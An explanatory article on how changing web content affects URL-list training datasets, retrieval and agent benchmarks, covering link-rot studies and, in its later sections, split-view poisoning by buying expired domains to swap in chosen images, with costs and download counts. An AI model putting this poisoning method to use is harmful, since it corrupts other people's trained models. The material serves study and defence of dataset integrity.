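# How changing web content affects AI training datasets, retrieval and agent benchmarks

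## What a fixed dataset is and why web data is not one

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing a model. Researchers usually treat a dataset as fixed, meaning that everyone who uses it gets the same examples, no matter when. Many of the largest datasets come from the web, as do the documents that AI search tools retrieve and the sites on which developers test AI agents. But web pages are not fixed. They disappear, their owners edit them, their addresses pass to new owners, and some servers send different pages to people and programs.

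Conceptual Captions, an image dataset from 2018, is a list of about 3.3 million image addresses with a caption for each. Some of those addresses led to pictures on a single website. Its owner presumably let the domain registration lapse, and the name passed to a squatter, a dealer who buys up names to resell them or to earn money from their visitors. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared the original images with what the addresses returned years later, and found that every request for an image on that domain returned an advertisement. The list of addresses and captions had not changed, so anyone who downloaded the dataset at that point and trained a model on it would have taught the model to connect descriptions of photographs with ads.

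### Addresses, domains and crawls

Each address in such a list is a URL (uniform resource locator), which names a domain (the registered name of a site) and usually a particular page or file there. A URL specifies where to send a request, but whoever runs the server at that moment decides what comes back. The web's designers intended this. The address of a newspaper's front page, for example, should return a different page every morning.

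Domain names cannot be owned permanently. Under the rules in *FAQs for Registrants* (2018) from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, a holder typically registers a name for one to ten years and then has to renew it. If the holder does not, the registrar (the company that handles registrations) may delete the name. The old holder then has 30 days to restore it, and five days after that the name becomes available to the first person who requests it. An expired domain is a name whose registration has lapsed, so that anyone may register it. Many registrations are not renewed. *The Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026) from DNIB gives renewal rates among the largest domain endings that range from 17.5% for .xyz to 81.6% for .uk. These figures include names that never had a website worth listing, so they probably overstate the risk that the domain in a typical dataset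 entry will expire.

A crawl is a collection of web pages copied by a program that follows links from page to page. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a new crawl about once a month. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. Each crawl is only a sample of the web, because the crawler generally takes a random subset of a site's pages, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Developers of language models filter these crawls and train on what is left. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 had filtered Common Crawl text in their training data.

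A crawl archive is a snapshot, a stored copy of web content as it was at a stated time. In a URL-list dataset such as Conceptual Captions, the maintainers publish web addresses with labels or captions, and users download the content themselves.

### The list is constant and the content is not

Carlini and colleagues, who call URL-list datasets "distributed datasets", write one as a set of pairs

$$\{(url_i, c_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

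where $c_i$ is the caption or label that goes with address $url_i$, and $t_i$ is the time at which the maintainer collected that entry. Let $x_i(t)$ stand for whatever the address returns at time $t$. The maintainer collected $x_i(t_i)$. A user who downloads the list at a later time $t'$ gets the pairs $(x_i(t'), c_i)$, and nothing in the list guarantees that $x_i(t') = x_i(t_i)$. Carlini and colleagues compare this to a confusion between two types in the programming language C. People treat the dataset as a pointer to data that cannot change, when what they have is an unchangeable pointer to data that can.

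These times are less precise than the notation suggests. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a list of 5.85 billion image-text pairs filtered from Common Crawl between September 2021 and January 2022, and estimates that a full download takes seven days on ten machines. The $t_i$ are therefore spread over months and a single user's $t'$ covers a week, so nobody saw the whole dataset at any one moment.

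Besides an address and a caption, an entry in LAION-5B has the image's dimensions, a score for how well image and text match, and automatic estimates of whether the image has a watermark or is pornographic. All of this belongs to $c_i$ and describes $x_i(t_i)$, so the scores stay the same if the image later changes. A user who relies on them to remove pornographic images may therefore be filtering on the old images, and a pornographic replacement will pass if the original was scored as clean. An attacker can exploit this through split-view poisoning, which means changing the content at a listed address after the maintainer has seen it and before users download it, for instance by buying an expired domain.

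The value of $x_i$ can depend on who requests it as well as when, because a server can send different content to different visitors, a practice known as cloaking. Two people who download the same list at the same minute may therefore get different data.

A snapshot removes both problems, since the maintainer stores $x_i(t_i)$ itself and every user gets the same bytes. Common Crawl describes its raw archive files as immutable once written. But a snapshot also preserves anything that was wrong with the content at the moment of capture. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but Carlini and colleagues point out that if a scheduled snapshot captures an article before the revert, the vandalised text stays in that snapshot permanently. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker times a short-lived edit to land just before the snapshot.

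### Why maintainers publish lists

The most obvious reason is storage. The images behind LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes. Schuhmann and colleagues say that they cannot offer archives because of the size, and that they did not save the raw data.

Copyright is another reason to release links instead of images. Schuhmann and colleagues do not own the rights to the images or the text. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, calls its releases "simply indexes to the internet" in *Questions, answered* and explains that it discarded the photos after computing the match scores. Anyone who offers a version with the images has rebuilt it independently.

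The privacy argument treats the instability of web data as a benefit. If a person finds their photograph through LAION-5B and gets the hosting site to delete it, the photograph drops out of the dataset with no action by the maintainers. *Understanding Aesthetics with Language* (2022), which introduces a dataset of photo critiques from Reddit, cites users' right to remove what they posted as its reason for having no archived copy. A maintainer who froze the content would take that right away. But a plain list of addresses cannot allow people to withdraw photographs without also allowing squatters to replace them with advertisements. Deletion also affects only later downloads, and LAION concedes that it can do nothing about past releases that circulate on file-sharing networks.

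### Three readers of the web

How much a change matters depends on when a system reads the page.

A developer downloads the training data once, at $t'$, and later changes to the web do not affect the model trained on it. Anything bad in the download also stays in the model. Data poisoning means placing content in training data to change how the trained model behaves. One possible result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an image classifier might work normally until a small sticker appears in the picture. Content planted on a web page may not reach the final training corpus, because crawlers miss pages and developers filter what the crawlers collect. The chance that it does is called its inclusion probability.

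In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for documents relevant to each question a user asks and adds them to the language model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. The documents may come from the live web or from a stored index, which holds snapshots of various ages. Either way, a bad page can affect an answer within seconds of the search, without any training. A corrected page can help just as quickly, provided the index is up to date.

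An evaluator reads pages at each test run. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule for AI agents, which are models that act in steps, for example by searching, clicking and filling in forms. In a live-web benchmark, the agent works on real websites as they are that day. In a self-hosted benchmark, it works on copies or simulations that the evaluator runs. An evaluator who compares model A, tested at time $t'_A$, with model B, tested at $t'_B$, assumes that the relevant pages were the same at both times, or at least equally hard.

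### Four kinds of change

*Predicting the longevity of resources shared in scientific publications* (2022) distinguishes link rot, where a web address stops returning any usable content, from content drift, where the address still works but what it returns has changed. Link rot is usually visible because the download fails, but drift is harder to notice because the download succeeds.

Most drift is probably innocent. A site owner compresses images or rewrites an article, or a shop changes its prices. The squatter's advertisement also counts as innocent, since the squatter presumably wanted advertising money and had no interest in anyone's model. An attacker can change content in the same way, and from the outside the two kinds of change can look identical. When Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions for signs of an attack, they first looked for domains with a new owner and images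 that looked different, and found only the squatter. They then compared cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any byte of a file changes, and two more domains looked suspicious. Both turned out to belong to their original owners, whose domain records had lapsed for a while and whose sites now served re-encoded versions of the same pictures. A perceptual hash, a fingerprint meant to stay the same under small visual changes, would raise fewer such false alarms, though an attacker can craft an image to fool it.

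The distinction matters because harm does not grow in proportion to the number of changed items. Models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, but Carlini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deliberate poisoning worked with as little as 0.001% of the data. It is therefore hard to judge the danger from the number of altered images without also knowing who altered them and why.

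New pages are a separate problem because they can appear even when every listed address still returns the same content. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, about a third of the 2.14 billion pages in that month's archive. Some of those pages must be old ones that the crawler had not reached before, so the figure does not measure how fast the web grows. New pages are a danger to evaluators when they contain the answers to a test. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent retrieves test questions or answers from the web during the test.

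Crossing the four kinds of change with the three readers gives the following grid.

| | Trainer | Retrieval system | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | Fewer examples than the list promises | No source for an answer that was available last month | A task that no agent can finish |
| Innocent change | Captions that no longer fit their images | A different answer, possibly a better one | A stored answer that is now wrong |
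| Hostile change | Poisoned examples, perhaps a backdoor | False or malicious text in the model's input | Content that the tester never approved |
| New pages | No effect on a fixed list; new material in the next crawl | More to find, reliable or not | Test answers within the agent's reach |

### What the fixed-dataset assumption buys

For a trainer, the main benefit of a fixed dataset is that a second team can train on the same data and check the first team's result. *Fingerprinting and Building Large Reproducible Datasets* (2023) explains how this fails for collections of software projects. A developer can rewrite a project's recorded history, and afterwards nobody can recover the state it was in when the researchers selected it. Recording the collection date $t_i$ does not solve this, because the date identifies a version without providing a copy of it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018),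 a standard questionnaire for dataset documentation, asks whether linked resources will "exist, and remain constant, over time" and whether an official archive exists. Schuhmann and colleagues answer no to both questions in their datasheet for LAION-5B.

Repeatability matters less to users of a retrieval system, who often want today's answer rather than last year's. It still matters when an engineer has to explain a harmful answer, because the engineer needs the page as it was at the time of the query, and the live URL may no longer return that version.

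The second benefit of fixed data is that somebody can check it once and everyone afterwards can rely on that check. With a URL list, the check covers only $x_i(t_i)$ and in effect stops applying once the content changes. Advance inspection helps even less with a system that searches the open web, because nobody knows beforehand which pages it will read. Inspection can miss problems even when the data is fixed. LAION filtered LAION-5B before release, but in December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the list still contained links to illegal content, and LAION withdrew it. If LAION had published a snapshot, the download would have contained the illegal images themselves.

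Evaluators depend most on comparability. Suppose model A completes 60% of a live-web benchmark's tasks in March and model B completes 66% in September. On a fixed benchmark, that gap would be evidence about the models, subject to chance variation, but on live sites part of it could come from a site simplifying its checkout page in June, or from model B finding a blog post with worked solutions published after March. Running both models on the same day removes most of that uncertainty, but it requires retesting model A whenever a new competitor appears, and the March score is then of little use.

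## How fast web pages disappear and change

Estimates of how much of the web has disappeared range from about a quarter to about two thirds, depending mostly on which pages the researchers start from. The blog post *pew research on link rot* (2024) lists studies going back to 1999 and says the early interest arose because search engines have to revisit pages to keep their indexes current. Three recent studies are large enough to show what is likely to happen to a long list of web addresses.

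### Three studies of dead links

The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl's archives, about 91,000 for each year from 2013 to 2023, and requested them again in October and early November 2023. By then, 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, as were 25% of the pages from all years together. In 16% of the full sample, the page was gone but its site still worked, and in another 9% the whole domain was dead.

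Pew's 25% figure may be slightly low. The yearly samples were about equal in size, and their loss rates average nearly 27%. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), the Internet Archive's re-analysis of Pew's data, reports the same figure. Pew's yearly chart uses a slightly broader definition of a dead page than its methods section does, which could explain the difference.

For *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), Garg, Alam and colleagues sampled 27.3 million web addresses that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had first saved between 1996 and 2021. They requested each address in June 2023, followed the redirects in September, and found 64.7% dead. For 22% of the sample, the domain itself no longer existed.

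Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain (2021), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, studied 2.28 million external links that The New York Times provided from its online articles published between 1996 and mid-2019. They tested the 72% that were deep links, which lead to a particular page rather than a site's front page, and found that 25% of those no longer worked. The share of broken links was 6% for links from 2018, 43% for 2008 and 72% for 1998.

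### Why the rates differ

Page age cannot be the main reason that Garg and colleagues found a larger share of dead pages than Chapekis and colleagues did at Pew, although Garg's sample goes back to 1996 and older pages have had longer to vanish. In Garg's sample, about 60% of the addresses that the Wayback Machine first saved between 2012 and 2021 were dead in 2023. In the Pew sample, only 22% to 38% of the pages from each year between 2013 and 2021 had disappeared.

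A more likely reason is how each study sampled pages. Garg and colleagues dated an address by its first archived copy, when the page was probably fairly new. Chapekis and colleagues dated a page by the crawl they found it in, and a page in the 2015 crawl could already have been online for ten years. Such a page had survived the period when pages are most likely to disappear before the study began. Long-lived pages also have more chances to turn up in any given crawl, so Pew's sample probably over-represents them.

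How long a web page lasts also depends heavily on its type of address. Among the addresses that were dead by 2023, front pages had lasted a median of 8.8 years and deep links only 1.3 years. These medians exclude every page that was still alive, so they are not the life expectancy of a typical web page, but they do show that deep links are more fragile. A list of images or articles consists almost entirely of deep links.

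The researchers also used different definitions of a dead page. A server answers each request with a status code, such as 200 for success, 403 for a refusal or 404 for a page it cannot find. Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone only if the internet's directory of domain names (the DNS) had no entry for its domain or the server sent one of nine error codes. They counted pages that took too long to load as still available. Garg and colleagues counted a page as dead if it returned any error code, timed out or had a broken redirect.

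Redirects that work are harder to classify. In June 2023, 40% of Garg and colleagues' addresses redirected visitors. Most of the redirects the team could follow to the end were trivial, such as a switch from http to https. But 3.5 million led to a substantially different address, and Garg and colleagues note that these could be considered dead even if a page loads. Some led to a site's front page, a login screen or an online pharmacy, and 489 addresses on 82 domains led to the same YouTube video, a copy of the song used in "rickrolling" pranks. Counting all 3.5 million as dead would raise the death rate by up to 13 percentage points.

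When samples are more alike, the results can be close. The Internet Archive found that 40% of about 88,000 external links from 2013 New York Times articles were dead, compared with 38% of Pew's 2013 pages. The Wayback Machine has copies of about half of the dead pages in Pew's general sample, so pages that disappear from the live web are not always lost.

### Is the loss steady?

The simplest model of link rot assumes that pages die at a constant rate $\lambda$, so that the share still accessible after $t$ years is

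$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If 38% of pages disappear in ten years, then $S(10) = 0.62$ and $\lambda = -\ln(0.62)/10 \approx 0.048$, or about 4.8% a year. The half-life, the time until half the pages are gone, is $\ln 2/\lambda \approx 14.5$ years. (Pew's 2013 pages were in fact closer to ten and a half years old at the check, which would make the half-life about 15 years.)

The younger pages can be used to test this model. Pew found that 8% of its pages from 2023 had disappeared after about half a year, rather than a full year. Chapekis and colleagues took the pages from a crawl in March and April 2023 and checked them that autumn.

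| Year of crawl | Approximate time until the check | Pages lost | Expected loss at 4.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 years | 8% | 2% |
| 2022 | 1.5 years | 15% | 7% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% | 11% |
| 2019 | 4.5 years | 32% | 19% |
| 2017 | 6.5 years | 26% | 27% |
| 2015 | 8.5 years | 31% | 33% |
| 2013 | 10.5 years | 38% | 39% |

In the first half-year, more than three times as many pages disappeared as the constant-rate model predicts. The loss then slows, and the older samples are close to the model's predictions. At the initial pace, half the pages would be gone in about four years.

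Part of the 8% may not be permanent loss, because some of the nine error codes, such as 503 (service unavailable), can be temporary, and a few pages would fail on any given day regardless of age. Each row also covers a different set of pages, which is how the 2017 pages could do better than the 2019 pages.

Other studies also mostly found that the heaviest losses come early. About half of the dead deep links in Garg and colleagues' sample had died within a year of their first archived copy. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* cites two older studies of links in academic papers. One found an initial loss of 20% followed by 10% a year, and the other found an initial loss of 23% followed by 5% a year. However, some of the addresses counted as lost in the second study had never worked. When its researchers checked 300 invalid addresses, 32% contained syntax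 errors or were made-up examples.

The New York Times links do not fit Pew's pattern, in which losses are steepest in the first two or three years. Comparing links from 2018 with those from 2008 gives a loss of about 5% a year, and comparing 2008 with 1998 gives about 7%, so if anything the older links broke faster. Journalists may seldom link to pages that vanish within months, or the sites of the 1990s may have been less durable. A list of links collected from an ordinary crawl will probably follow Pew's pattern.

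### Error pages that report success

All of these counts rely on status codes, which servers do not always send correctly. When a page has been deleted, many sites return an error message or their front page with the success code 200. Researchers call this a soft 404. A program can detect one by also requesting a random address on the same server that almost certainly does not exist. If both responses look the same, the original page is probably gone.

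*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) reviews earlier work on soft 404s, which are missing pages for which the server returns code 200 instead of an error. Bar-Yossef and colleagues, who introduced the random-address test for detecting them, found that about 29% of the dead links in their sample were soft 404s. Prieto and colleagues found that 7.35% of servers answer requests for unknown documents with code 200. The random-address test does not detect parked domains, where a squatter's placeholder has replaced the whole site.

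Chapekis and colleagues counted soft 404s as accessible. If soft 404s still made up 29% of dead pages, Pew's 25% would capture only 71% of the true loss, or about 35%. The 29% figure is old, however, and it is doubtful that it still applies. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), the Old Dominion project's poster, reports a preliminary analysis in which soft 404s did not seem to inflate the number of live pages.

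Status codes can also make working pages look dead. Many sites block automated visitors, often with code 403, 429 (too many requests) or 503. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* cites a study of 10,000 popular sites in which 7% to 15% blocked the researchers' visits, depending on the browser configuration. Chapekis and colleagues included 503 in their nine codes, but not 403 or 429. Garg and colleagues counted all three as dead, so some of the pages in their 64.7% would probably have opened normally for a person with a browser.

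Someone downloading a dataset can't get deleted or blocked images, but another team on a different network may be able to get the blocked ones.

### How much of an AI dataset is left

Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein (2023), in *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets*, tested 24 URL-list datasets containing more than 270 million addresses and found that over 20% of the content was no longer available. Older datasets had generally lost more, but the correlation with age was not statistically significant, partly because the researchers did not know the release dates of individual addresses. Servers also returned 42 different status codes in the 400s, several of which have no agreed meaning.

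DataComp-1B, a list of about 1.39 billion images with captions, is a larger and more recent case. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,121,356,767 valid addresses, or about 81% of the list. The true survival rate may be higher, because this count seems to leave out most duplicates already. The full list contains about 148 million duplicate addresses, but removing duplicates from the valid ones took away only 2.9 million. If so, about 90% of the roughly 1.24 billion distinct addresses on the list still worked.

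*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports another download of images from DataComp. By 3 April 2026, the download program had tried 371.8 million addresses, 39.5% of its target list, and had fetched a file from 76.1% of them. Servers returned a 403 error (access refused) for 6.5% of the addresses and a 404 error (not found) for 6.4%. For another 2.9%, the domain name no longer resolved.

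The two results do not show that DataComp's survival rate fell from 81% to 76% in about two years. The first figure could just as well be 90%, and the second covers only the addresses the program had reached by a certain date, which may not be typical of the rest of the list. Chun and colleagues counted valid addresses and Oh and colleagues counted fetched files, with different software on different networks, so the number of refusals could differ even on the same day. To measure decay, a team would have to draw one random sample of addresses and request it at regular intervals with the same program from the same place.

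Bowers and colleagues found that deep links to .gov and .edu addresses, which belong mainly to American government bodies and universities, failed more often than others. These institutions keep the same domain but regularly reorganise their sites, which can break many deep links at once. The White House site, for instance, changes fundamentally with each new administration. A list that links mostly to established institutions is therefore not necessarily safer.

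### How much the surviving pages change

Content drift is harder to measure than link rot, because somebody has to decide how much change counts.

Bowers and colleagues had human reviewers open 4,500 randomly chosen links that still worked and mark a link as drifted if it no longer led to the information the article had referred to. For example, a 2008 article had linked to the page of a New York City Council member, but by the time of the review the same address led to the page of whoever then held the seat. Overall, 13% of the working links had drifted, including 4% of those from 2019 and 25% of those from 2009. Since a quarter of all deep links were already dead and 13% of the rest had drifted, about 35% of deep links no longer gave readers what the journalist had seen.

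Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) compared texts much more strictly in *RefinedGAW*, which merges crawls of German academic websites from 2012 to 2025 into one dataset. They identified each text by a cryptographic hash, so a text with one corrected typo counts as a new text. Of 111 million distinct texts from web pages, only 32% appeared in more than one of the 26 crawls, compared with 58% of the texts from PDF files. Much of this low overlap arises because a single crawl reaches only about half of the pages it could reach and some pages disappear between crawls. But the PDF files came from the same crawls, so the gap suggests that web pages change more often than PDFs or disappear sooner.

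For images, researchers can use CLIP, a model that converts a picture or a caption into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that similar content gets similar vectors. If $f(x)$ is the vector for the original image and $f(x')$ the vector for the image now at the same address, their similarity is

$$s(x, x') = \frac{f(x) \cdot f(x')}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(x') \rVert}$$

which equals 1 for identical pictures. A researcher who has kept the original images, or their vectors, could then count an image as modified whenever the similarity falls below a chosen threshold, say 0.99.

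A similarity threshold of 0.99 is so strict that an image can fall below it after a site crops it, compresses it more heavily or adds a watermark, even if the caption still fits. The re-encoded images in Conceptual Captions, for example, might count as modified although they still showed the same scenes. A count of modified images would therefore not measure how many captions are now wrong. Measuring that would require comparing each new image with its caption or asking people to check a sample.

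The threshold can also miss important changes. CLIP summarises what a picture shows, so the similarity may stay above 0.99 when someone adds a small sticker in one corner or an attacker makes a deliberately inconspicuous change.

The 13% of New York Times links that had drifted and the 68% of German web texts that appeared in only one crawl come from very different tests, so they are not estimates of the same drift rate. The test Bowers and colleagues used comes closest to what a trainer needs to check whether labels still fit, although they applied it to news links, not captioned images.

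### What the losses do to research

Suppose two teams download the same list of image addresses and each gets 80% of the images. If the same addresses fail for both, the teams have the same images, except for any that changed between the downloads. If the failures are independent, only 64% of the list is in both copies, and each team lacks a fifth of the other's images. The actual overlap is probably between 64% and 80%, because a deleted image is gone for everyone but a refused request may succeed from another network.

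Teams' filtering choices can widen the gap between datasets downloaded from the same addresses. Oh and colleagues got a usable image from only 39.6% of the addresses they tried, mainly because they discarded images whose shorter side was under 256 pixels. This size limit removed about 130 million images, compared with 89 million failed downloads. A second team with a lower limit would get a very different dataset even if it downloaded the images on the same day.

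Rebuilding a dataset to a fixed size can completely hide how many of its images have disappeared. In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) collected exactly 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a set of disaster photographs that its makers distribute as a list of URLs. Their program replaced each URL that permanently failed with another from the remaining 1.7 million. The resulting set contains only photographs that could still be downloaded, so the same procedure a year later could produce a different set. The program also guarded against partial files and error pages saved as images, but these checks do not establish that each file is the photograph the original annotators labelled.

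These losses matter more because addresses do not fail at random. A random 80% of a very large dataset would have nearly the same make-up as the whole, but links to specific pages stop working sooner than links to front pages, and when a domain fails, all of its pages become unavailable. In the New York Times study, 36% of the links in the Sports section were dead, against 13% in The Upshot, the paper's data-journalism section. Most of that difference came from the age of the links, but some sections still had more or fewer dead links than age would predict.

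Chapekis and colleagues found a more worrying imbalance on Twitter. Of 4.8 million tweets they followed from the spring of 2023, 18% had disappeared from public view by mid-June. Nearly half of the Turkish tweets and over 40% of the Arabic ones were gone, as were more than half of those from accounts with the default profile picture. Anyone who used a published list of links to download these tweets that summer would have collected too few in Turkish and Arabic, and too few from new or throwaway accounts. A spam or propaganda classifier trained on the remaining tweets could lack many of the most useful examples.

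The effect of missing images on a finished model is harder to isolate. Chun and colleagues trained a model on the part of DataComp-1B they could download, and it correctly classified 74.6% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, without training on any of its examples. A list with a tenth or a fifth of its entries missing is clearly still useful, but measuring what the missing images would have added would require a second model, trained in the same way on the complete list.

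Losses also make published comparisons harder to interpret. Chun and colleagues compare their 74.6% with 73.5% for an existing CLIP model that had processed the same number of training examples. The new training method could explain the difference, but the two models' data would also differ if the older model's developers had an earlier and fuller download. The gap was smaller in shorter runs with both models trained on DataComp-1B (67.8% against 67.2%), but the shorter training could also explain that.

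Missing pages and posts sometimes come back. About 6% of the tweets that Chapekis and colleagues followed disappeared and later reappeared, for instance because a suspended account was reinstated. An address on an expired domain can also start working again if a new owner registers the domain.

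## Poisoning a dataset by buying expired domains

Whoever registers an expired domain controls every address on it, including the previous owner's old addresses that datasets still list. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could cheaply use this control to put chosen images into other people's training data, an attack called split-view poisoning.

### How the attack works

Suppose a gardening site hosts 500 photographs, and in 2021 a maintainer adds their addresses to a URL-list dataset, with captions copied from the site's pages. The site's owner later stops paying for the domain. After the grace periods, the name becomes available again, and for a while every request for the photographs fails. Then a stranger registers the name and serves different pictures at the same addresses. The list still contains those addresses, so anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets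 the stranger's pictures with the original captions.

In the notation used earlier, the attacker chooses $x_i(t')$ for every download time $t'$ after the purchase but cannot add, remove or change any address $url_i$ or caption $c_i$ in the list. The list is public, though, so an attacker who wants to mislabel a picture as an apple can look for lapsed domains that come with captions about apples. One who doesn't care about the subject can choose the domains with the most listed images per dollar.

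An attacker who keeps renewing the domain also doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset. However, copies downloaded before the purchase are unaffected, so attacking an old dataset only works if people still download it.

Buying an expired domain is the simplest way to get this control. Carlini and colleagues mention others, such as hacking a website, coercing its owner or altering unencrypted traffic on its way to the user. In July 2024, Krebs on Security reported that criminals could take over more than a million domain names because of authentication weaknesses at web hosts and registrars.

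The attack works only if users don't compare what they download with what the maintainer saw, for instance by checking a cryptographic hash. When the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2024, its reviewers objected that an attack that works only without standard protections doesn't expose a fundamental flaw in them. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these protections, including three released after the attack was public. Both points seem right, since the attack is unsophisticated but for years would have worked on almost any large image list.

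### How much of each dataset was for sale

To find out how much an attacker could buy, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres in different regions, in May 2022 and again in August. They called a domain expired only if all four lookups reported that it did not exist. They called an expired domain buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale that August. They left out domains that a squatter already owned, since buying those tends to be slow and expensive.

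They then calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. The table below covers eight of the ten datasets and one that appeared later. The first three are collections of face photographs labelled with people's names. LAION-2B-en is the English part of LAION-5B, and COYO-700M is another large list of images with captions. The last column multiplies each dataset's size by the share for sale.

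| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Approximate entries buyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
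| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | 55,000 |

The shares for sale are minimums, presumably because the team asked for prices on only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for the ten datasets, which does not match its own table.)

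Older datasets generally have a larger share of their entries on expired domains, though COYO-700M has a larger share than several older datasets. But the newer datasets are so much bigger that the same money buys control of far more images. With $1,000, an attacker could control 0.61% of FaceScrub, about 600 photographs, or 0.05% of LAION-400M, about 200,000 images. The old face datasets are easier targets if poisoning depends on the share of bad data, but the newer datasets are easier if it depends on the number of bad examples. The training test described below suggests that the number matters a great deal.

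The study's best-known result is that $60 was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. This is a yearly cost, because registrations have to be renewed, and it is based on Google Domains prices from July 2023. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. Carlini and colleagues chose that proportion because earlier experiments had poisoned similar models with 0.01% bad data, although the attacker in those experiments could also write the captions.

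A dataset can be vulnerable from the day it is released. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, during Carlini and colleagues' study, and they checked it the same day. Domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale for less than $1,000 in total. The makers had spent nearly a year collecting the dataset, so some of the domains they visited early on had expired before they released the list.

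### Who was still downloading

An attacker who controls part of a dataset gains nothing if everyone uses copies downloaded years ago. To measure how many people were still downloading images from the lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. From August 2022 they ran a server that recorded every request to these domains. The images were already unavailable, so downloaders lost nothing when the server answered their requests with a "not found" error.

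The team bought the domains but did not poison the datasets. Carlini writes in the abstract for the talk *Practical poisoning of machine learning models* that the domains gave the team control over 0.01% of each dataset.

The server received about 15 million requests a month, most of which had nothing to do with datasets. Search engines and other crawlers visit old domains too. The researchers therefore counted a download only if one internet address met two conditions within a period of time:

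- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's URLs on the team's domains, including at least one on each of the six. (They call this the recall requirement.)
- At least half of its requests to the team's domains were for URLs in that dataset. (This is the precision requirement.)

A crawler that follows links is unlikely to request almost exactly the images on one list from six unrelated domains. For Conceptual Captions, 2,401 internet addresses sent 51,000 image requests a month. Of these addresses, 2,007 met the precision requirement, 70 met the recall requirement and 64 met both. Those 64 sent 28,000 of the monthly requests. The paper's table gives a lower figure for the same dataset, at least 29 downloads a month, and Carlini and colleagues do not explain the difference.

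Two other patterns in the traffic suggested that these visitors were downloading datasets. The URLs in the lists are in random order, yet many visitors requested them in exactly that order, some over a few hours and others over several weeks. And 77% of the traffic carried the browser identification that img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading image lists, sends by default. That identification is for a version of Firefox from early 2020, which few people would still have been using.

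The team counted over 800 downloads in six months that it could have poisoned. The true number may be higher, since anyone who spread a download across several IP addresses would not have met the recall requirement. People also rarely downloaded the billion-image lists in full and more often used smaller datasets drawn from them, which would include some of the same image URLs. However, some of the 800 downloads may have been made by students trying out a tool, and the team cannot tell from the logs how many led to a trained model that anyone used.

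Those logs are about four years old, and some of the lists have changed since. Because the original LAION-5B was withdrawn, *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a filtered replacement. The study drew 10,000 image-text pairs to compare with generated images, and kept only entries whose addresses still responded. That check removes dead links, but a domain with a new owner would pass because its server responds.

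Maintainers have also continued to publish lists. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes DataComp CommonPool, the follow-up to LAION-5B, as containing URLs and no images. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), developers of image generators have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell who still uses LAION or how much commercial models depend on such lists.

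### What a thousand replaced images did

Controlling some of the images matters only if it changes the trained model. Earlier researchers had poisoned models of this kind, but they used datasets of about 3 million images and could also control the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack would still work on LAION-400M, which is over a hundred times larger, when the attacker could not change the captions.

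They trained a CLIP model. To classify a picture $x$, such a model compares the picture's vector $f(x)$ with the vector $g(c_k)$ for each possible label $c_k$ and picks the most similar:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \frac{f(x) \cdot g(c_k)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(c_k) \rVert}$$

An attacker who can move $f(x)$ close enough to the vector for "apple" can therefore make the model call the picture an apple.

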